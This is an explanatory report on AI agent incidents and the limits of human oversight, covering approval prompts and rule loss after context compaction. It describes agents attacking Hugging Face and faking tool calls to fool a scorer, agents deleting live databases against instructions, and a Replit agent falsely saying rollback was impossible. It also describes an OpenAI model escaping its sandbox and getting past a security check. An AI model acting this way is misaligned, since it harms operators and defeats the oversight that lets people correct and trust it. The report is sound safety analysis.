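Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' role in the incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

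Many of these agents had been given tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined anyway, largely because they thought it would help the group.

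The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people. They are still a problem for anyone who plans to oversee agents by reading the logs afterwards, because successful tampering would be hard to detect.

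The investigation had limits that matter for oversight. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions with the investigators in advance. It could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. How OpenAI detected and handled the incident was out of scope, so the account of the June alert and the decision to continue relies on OpenAI's own statements. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and sometimes took the agents' side.

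### How the two cases compare

In both cases, most of the trouble started when agents could not finish a task as intended. They then kept working for hours or days with their normal safeguards switched off, and the people responsible learned of the harm after it was over. Both companies were also wrong about what their agents could reach. OpenAI had deliberately shared one credential across many workloads, but did not expect supposedly isolated agents to use it to communicate. The agents also needed previously unknown software flaws to get out.

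The cases call for different precautions. Anthropic or Irregular could have found the open connection before the first run by trying to reach an outside address from the test machines. The same check at OpenAI would probably have found nothing, since the agents had no direct connection and had to break through another service. OpenAI's best chance to intervene came later, when staff saw the warning signs and could have paused the run until they understood them. Anthropic had no comparable warning because nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. It has since introduced live monitoring and stricter requirements for testing partners.

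The records also differ in how far a later reviewer can trust them. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions, so the transcripts contained a usable account of the intrusions, though no one read them for months. At OpenAI, some agents had begun to alter the record of their own actions during the run.

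## What happened when working agents had more access than their tasks needed?

The agents at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In the four cases below, agents doing ordinary work used credentials and tools that people had given them or left within reach, which gave them far more access than the work required. Three of the agents erased live databases, and the fourth ran up a bill of $6,531.

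### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, says the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the company's production data while doing a routine job in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the incident to 24 April, which matches Crane's account.

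The agent came across a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. This removed the live database and the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

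Crane found out quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, drivers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping the rental companies reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

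On 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the recovery appeared to be complete. The agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on Railway's behalf that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site.

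Railway and Crane disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but this token covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. These limits only partly answer Crane's complaint, because they restrict where a token works, not which actions it allows. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, even a token limited to the live environment might have let the agent delete the database there.

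### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. He managed its course platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had recently moved to a new computer and left this file on the old one.

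Late on 26 February, Grigorev had Claude Code use Terraform to set up a second website on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Without the state file, Terraform treated everything as missing and began rebuilding it. He noticed the list of new resources was far too long and stopped the work, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to delete only those.

While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said it would switch to Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates another way. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command deleted the database, the servers and the network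 behind the platform.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but the missing file explains only the duplicates. Terraform could destroy the live platform only after Grigorev corrected that mistake by restoring the old file, which changed what the next command would delete.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. The automatic snapshots disappeared too. Grigorev discovered the loss at about 11 p.m., when he checked the site soon after the command finished. He bought a higher level of AWS support to get a faster response, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS staff found a snapshot he could not see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

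Claude had advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service for building software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He then declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the program. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

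The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters and said Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used the same database for development and live data, a configuration error that SaaStr admitted it had never imagined.

Lemkin does not seem to have been watching when the records were deleted. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he ordered the freeze and later returned to the project to find them gone. SaaStr gives no time for the deletion, so it is unclear how long he took to notice.

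The agent then made recovery harder by telling Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself and suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the option. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done but also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so ignorance could explain at least the false claim about recovery. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Anyone recovering from an agent's mistake should check such claims against the documentation.

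Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit says in its current documentation that changes made during development no longer directly modify a published app's live data. It also added a mode in which the agent can only plan, though SaaStr doubted this would enforce a freeze.

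### The DN42 scan, May 2026

DN42 is a hobbyist network where people practise running the kind of technology that connects the internet. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked to join so that it could index the network. In its request, which Lan Tian (2026) quotes in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, the agent mentioned a deadline the following week because its AWS key would then expire.

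This kind of index requires a port scan, which probes machines to see what services they offer. Many DN42 participants don't object to scans. Lan Tian explains that people usually announce a scan on the mailing list first, let others opt out and keep the rate of requests reasonable.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other AWS services, so that it could scan at 20 gigabits per second. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated all the servers and services. DN42 participants estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

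The agent's operator had approved the project and given the agent full AWS access with no spending limit. They noticed the problem about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894.

An ordinary budget alert might not have helped much. InfoQ notes that AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. AWS's activity log records the creation of a server within minutes, so an alert based on that log could have reached the operator before most of the money was spent.

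Other people were watching the agent the whole time. After it had shown what Lan Tian described as malicious intent, participants tacitly agreed to waste its AWS resources and gave it pointless work, such as calculating how long it would take to scan an enormous block of addresses. They may have caused some of the bill. The agent's key had no spending limit, and using a better agent would not have changed that, although the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

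### How the four cases compare

| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | Replit | DN42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong setting** | A token meant for web domains could delete data | The active state file listed the live platform | Development and live data shared a database | The AWS key had no spending limit |
| **Action** | Deleted a storage volume | Ran Terraform's "destroy" command | Deleted the database during a freeze | Rented large servers repeatedly |
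| **Loss** | Live database and accessible backups | Live platform, database and snapshots | Records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | $6,531.30 |
| **Time to detection** | Within 10 minutes | Probably minutes | Unclear | About a day |
| **Recovery** | Railway restored the data about three days later | AWS restored the data after about 24 hours | Lemkin recovered the data | AWS cut the bill to $1,894 |
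| **Was a person watching?** | Unclear | Yes | Apparently not | Not the operator |
| **Most useful single change** | A delay before permanent deletion | Separate infrastructure for the new site | Separate databases | A limit on the size and number of servers |

Grigorev is the only owner known to have followed the agent's work as it happened. He caught one fault, which produced a long list of resources that obviously should not have been there. Within about an hour he missed another, which depended on which file Terraform was using. The agent's explanation for its next command sounded sensible, and he wrote that the command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform did not ask him to confirm it.

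At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for an observer to notice the request, understand it and step in. Someone following the run might have become suspicious earlier, when the agent began looking for a token in unrelated files. If the agent had asked for approval, the reviewer would still have needed to know what the volume contained, because the request identified it only by a string of letters and numbers.

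A delay before permanent deletion would have protected PocketOS whatever the token allowed. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so he would have had time to reverse it. But the incident happened on a Friday afternoon, and if the agent had been working unattended and nobody had looked until Monday morning, the 48 hours would have run out.

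For DataTalks.Club, the separation that Claude had recommended would have been the best safeguard, because the agent would have had no reason to work with a file that listed the course platform. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but he points out that a command can still switch it off. An agent with enough access could run that command. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argued that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

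Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's live records even if the agent had ignored the freeze. In the DN42 case, Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive types of server. That would have stopped the agent's original plan, but the agent kept making copies, so the number of servers would need a limit too. A quick alert could also have reduced the loss. If the charges built up evenly over 24 hours, at about $272 an hour, stopping the agent after 30 minutes would have kept the bill to about $136.

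All three database owners got their data back through copies or features they had not known about or had believed unavailable. For PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, their hosting companies each held a copy that neither the customer nor, apparently, the agent could reach. Both were lucky, since neither had planned to rely on it. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and automatically restores one every night to check that it works.

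### How reliable are these accounts?

Most of the details come from people with a stake in the story. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers, while Railway was defending its product and promoting its own tools for agents. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. SaaStr's account of the Replit incident omits part of the sequence of instructions and replies. Lan Tian belongs to the community that was deliberately misleading the DN42 agent. Grigorev's account is the most convincing of the four because he gives a detailed timeline and takes the blame.

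The agents' own explanations are even less trustworthy, because a model asked why it did something can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason guided its behaviour. Crane's agent told him it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and Futurism warned that his account relied heavily on this explanation. Replit's agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. The commands and the missing data are much better evidence than either agent's explanation.

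These four publicised cases, like the larger collections of incidents, cannot show how often such losses occur, because nobody has counted the runs that went well. Publicity may also make recovery look easier than it usually is. Crane's complaint had spread widely online before Railway recovered his data, and a small company without an audience might have waited longer or lost its records permanently.

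## Can a person approve every action?

Requiring an agent to get a person's permission before each action could prevent losses like those at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. The person who set the task knows what they meant by it, and often knows things the agent doesn't, such as which customers depend on a database. They can refuse an action before it does any harm, while an alert or a backup helps only afterwards. They are also responsible for the result, so they have a reason to be careful.

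A user who tells an agent to "clean up" a pull request knows whether that includes overwriting the branch's history. Software struggles to judge what the user has agreed to. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reviews dangerous actions that Anthropic's automated checker let through. In most of them, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

Governments also want people to keep this role. On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on adopting agents. The guidance calls for human approval of high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes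 or irreversible steps but considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

All of this assumes that the person reads the request and understands it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of that assumption. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

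Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so regular breaks would not have made them reliable.

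In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They may just prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing, but people who reject that many plans must be reading a good share of them.

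### How far to trust the result

The artificial setting may have made the testers careless. The code wasn't theirs, so a deleted file wouldn't have affected them, and they may have assumed they couldn't do real damage in a study. A developer with a live database has more to lose and knows the project better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and the commands were more obviously dangerous than many real ones.

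Each tester saw only one altered prompt, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people who saw it at different points and does not track one person's attention over time. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The experiment also cannot show whether people become more careful after a near miss.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the article announcing that automated checks would replace most prompts by default. Willison (2026) agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but wanted more independent verification of the company's separate claims about resisting planted instructions.

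People did much better in two studies from outside the company. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of the 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day, and they blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), reviewers using a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests.

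Participants in both studies had an easier task. They only had to judge requests, and they finished in about 11 and 20 minutes respectively. Bad requests were also common, making up seven of the 18 in Yan's study and half in the other. The 13.6% came from longer sessions in which people had other work to do and dangerous requests were rare. Those conditions are much closer to how developers use agents, but the figure is not a fixed limit on human reviewers.

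Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, about 11 instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan recruited some of this group later. Some approvals may also have been sensible. For example, most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the study counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it.

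### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, with 7 for deleting rows from a live database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had requested the action.

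Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Developers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Some may also have written broad permission rules that let harmful commands through without a prompt. But sessions with the checker probably ran longer, which would make the checker look worse by giving the agent more time to do harm.

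The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose, using invented counts, that they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 sessions with the checker. About six sessions in the first group and seven in the second would be seriously harmful, even though the second has the lower percentage. This is why a company cannot use the result to estimate how much harm it would avoid by switching modes.

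### Why people stop noticing

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied people who supervised automated factories and aircraft. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch for faults. But Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Similarly, a click on "approve" is weak evidence that anyone read an AI agent's command.

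The half-hour figure goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth's work in the 1940s, which *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews along with the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, which suggests that reminding people to read the prompts is a weak main safeguard.

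Researchers still disagree about what declines as observers tire. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity (d′), which is how well someone can tell a target from a non-target, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Tired observers may lose sensitivity or become more reluctant to report what they see. Klein and Feltmate add a simpler possibility, that the observers have stopped looking. The cause matters for approval prompts because clearer wording can help a reviewer who has trouble recognising dangerous commands, but not one who has stopped reading them.

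Later research on automation found a related problem called complacency, in which people check an automated system less often than they should. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. If the same holds for agents, reviewers will get worse at catching mistakes as mistakes become rarer.

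Some of this research applies only loosely to agents. In a typical vigilance experiment the target appears briefly and then disappears, while an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers, so the half-hour limit doesn't apply directly. But dangerous commands are probably still easier to miss when they are rare. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, targets made up between 2% and 36% of the displays, and people detected a larger share of them when they were more common, though they also raised more false alarms. One dangerous command among 50 prompts is 2%, the bottom of that range.

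### What the prompt shows

Even an alert reviewer can fail if the prompt leaves out information they need. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts did not explain what the command would do.

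Hossain and colleagues measured how much it helps to have better information. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. When the agent asks to send this file to the auditor, the recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the request shows that the agent put raw invoices in the file several steps earlier.

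The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
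| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People refused more safe requests as the information improved, so part of the gain came from greater suspicion. But they also became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The pooled figures imply that d′, a measure of this ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last version. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain, because the 95% credible interval for that last step ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

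Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, a thousand prompts would take more than nine hours. Reviewers who did as well as these volunteers would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. Another, with three hours to deliver, said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

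About three quarters of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Many also had firm limits, with 61.7% saying they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56.1% saying they would never give it full administrative control of a machine. These limits don't depend on anyone's attention if software enforces them, but a tired person can easily approve an exception at a prompt.

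Respondents probably overstated their attention to permissions. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of 13.6%, though the two figures come from different people in different settings. The respondents were volunteers and may also have had unusually strong views about agents.

Salerno and colleagues warn developers of these tools not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" 40 times may be tired or in a hurry, so software that learns from those clicks could give an agent standing permission for actions the person approved without paying attention.

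Refusing one command doesn't necessarily stop an agent from doing the same thing another way. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. He could not tell whether its new approach avoided what he had refused.

### Who controls what the reviewer sees

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agent tools make good oversight unrealistic. The same person has to pursue their own goal and act as safety inspector. They learn about the run mostly from the agent's plans, summaries and explanations. Without an independent view, they can only judge whether the agent's account sounds reasonable. Grigorev did this at DataTalks.Club when he accepted the agent's argument for the "destroy" command.

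This is the strongest part of their argument, and it suggests a practical fix, which is to log an agent's actions with a separate recorder. The information in the study by Hossain and colleagues came from such a recorder, which ignored the agent's own description of what it did. A separate recorder also makes it harder for an agent to mislead a reviewer with faked tool calls, like those in OpenAI's test runs.

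Mitchell and colleagues also claim that overseeing agents gradually erodes the skills that oversight requires. This is plausible, and Bainbridge saw the same risk for factory operators who rarely took manual control. But much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and does not show how quickly people lose their skills when they approve agents' actions. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen.

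Their remedies include reviewing related actions as a batch, rotating reviewers, and giving the job to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. That danger seems smaller here, since a planted command never has to run and a little less trust might be healthy. Anthropic's experiment was in effect such a check, and a company could run the same one on its own staff.

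### Which decisions to leave to a person

Approval works best for a small number of decisions that a person can understand and has reason to think about. A plan is a good candidate because it comes before the work starts and describes the purpose as well as the steps. But the agent may not follow the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as an accurate guide to what the agent will do. Something outside the agent therefore still has to check for departures from the plan.

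Rare, irreversible steps are the other good candidate for human review. At the rate Anthropic estimated, a run of a thousand actions would include about eight of them, which a person could review in less than five minutes at 33 seconds each. A larger share of the prompts would also matter, which should help people stay alert. This depends on software that can pick out these steps and on prompts that state the consequence, such as "this deletes the live customer database and its backups". Anthropic promotes its automated checker but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

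An unattended run can't rely on prompts, because nobody is there to answer them. If the software waits, an agent that asks a question at 1 a.m. may do nothing until morning. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it ends the run if the checker has blocked too many actions. That is a sensible default, similar to Bainbridge's advice to shut a process down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. But people who want finished work by morning then have a reason to remove the prompts beforehand, and 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

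Sending the request to someone's phone only partly solves this. Bainbridge observed that factory operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person woken by a one-line request has none of that context and can get back to sleep fastest by approving it. The software should treat no answer as a refusal.

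## Will the agent keep to its instructions and stop when it should?

An unattended agent needs limits that hold when nobody is there to answer a prompt. An operator can write a limit in the agent's instructions, such as "don't delete anything until I tell you to", or have software enforce it, for example with a credential that can read emails but not delete them. The written limit fails if the instruction drops out of the model's context, or if the model doesn't recognize that it applies or doesn't follow it. The credential still blocks deletion in those cases, unless the agent finds a way around it.

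Written limits can express things that software struggles to check, such as "keep anything I might need for my tax return". But they fail more easily than limits enforced by software, as the code freeze at Replit did.

### An email agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails.

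Willison reproduced Yue's explanation that the size of her inbox triggered compaction. When a run approaches the limit on how much text the model can read at once, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary without the original text. Yue said her instruction disappeared in this step. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox.

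Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. A screenshot shows her messages growing more urgent from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer it was working on and end the program there.

Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshot spared recent messages and a list of emails to keep, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration. Yue was unsure of the full cause. She had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but told another user that she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

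Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 summaries had kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37%).

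Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries had also changed the task. In one example, a request for suggestions had become an instruction to delete promotional emails and spam.

The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, and it shows why her weeks of testing were a poor guide. A small inbox may never trigger compaction, and such rules also survive compaction better when the history is short. In one set of conversations, the summaries kept about 90% of the rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At roughly ten times that length, the methods tested kept 17% on average across all the sets.

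### Which rules disappear

Stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating. The harness's instructions explicitly called for summaries to include constraints, but on average the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. Each summary drew on the previous one, so omitted rules did not return. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

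The researchers also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building by rereading its files, but a rule such as "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation.

This also makes the loss hard to notice. More frequent compaction did not measurably affect how well the two models with the largest context windows did the task. Someone who judges an overnight run by its results could therefore miss that the agent had been working without half its rules.

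Agents sometimes misbehave even when their rules are still in view. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the agents that cheated started before any compaction could have removed the rules. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives better evidence that losing a rule can cause a violation. Seven models worked under rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. None broke a rule that was still in view, but after compaction they broke rules in 30% of sessions. In a closer check of 81 of the compacted sessions, the agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 where the summary had dropped it and in none of the 18 where the summary had kept it.

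Chen used very short summaries, which probably raised the rate. In a separate test, violations fell from 28% with a 15-word summary to 7% with a 300-word one.

Whether an agent still follows a rule after compaction depends heavily on where the rule is written. Chen put the same rules in different places and found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rules were in the system message, a standing text that many harnesses keep intact. When the rules were in an ordinary user message, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues got a similar benefit by storing rules separately and adding them back after each summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Both fixes take little effort, and one of them is worth using in any long run.

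Models kept to general safety norms much better than to local rules. Violations rose by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number, but by 50 points for an organisation's own policies. Many of the rules that matter in an unattended run are local. For example, running a command on a database is normal work, and the agent can learn only from its instructions that a particular database is off limits.

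Agents can also become less reliable at following rules that are still in their context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), the worst-affected model obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth. It followed instructions to do something, such as adding a status line to each reply, 100% of the time. Each status line gives the model another example to copy, but obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that performance also fell by an average of 27% between the first and last turns when people added or replaced instructions at arbitrary points in a conversation.

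### OpenAI's long-running model

A model given two conflicting instructions can also follow the wrong one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had it attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions ask for a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox was meant to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and used it to publish its results.

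OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.

Earlier models had given up on the pull request when the sandbox blocked them. This suggests that they too had chosen the wrong instruction, and that the sandbox had prevented the mistake from having consequences. If so, the fault already existed, and a more persistent model exposed it. A setup that has been safe with one model may therefore need retesting when a newer model replaces it.

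In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security check blocked its first attempt, and the model then found a way past it. It told the user what it was doing, but in an unattended run such a message may go unread for hours.

OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs and that training to address this kept the model's behaviour acceptable for longer, but it gave no figures. It also added new tests and a monitor that follows the whole run, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. That statement covers this internal use, not the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month.

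### Does asking often mean asking at the right time?

Agents sometimes stop on their own. Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, which suggests that it can detect its own uncertainty to some extent.

But few of its stops concern risk. Anthropic had Claude classify why the agent stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get approval before acting in 11%, and to request missing credentials or access in 12%. The PocketOS agent could have requested access, but instead it used a token it found in an unrelated file.

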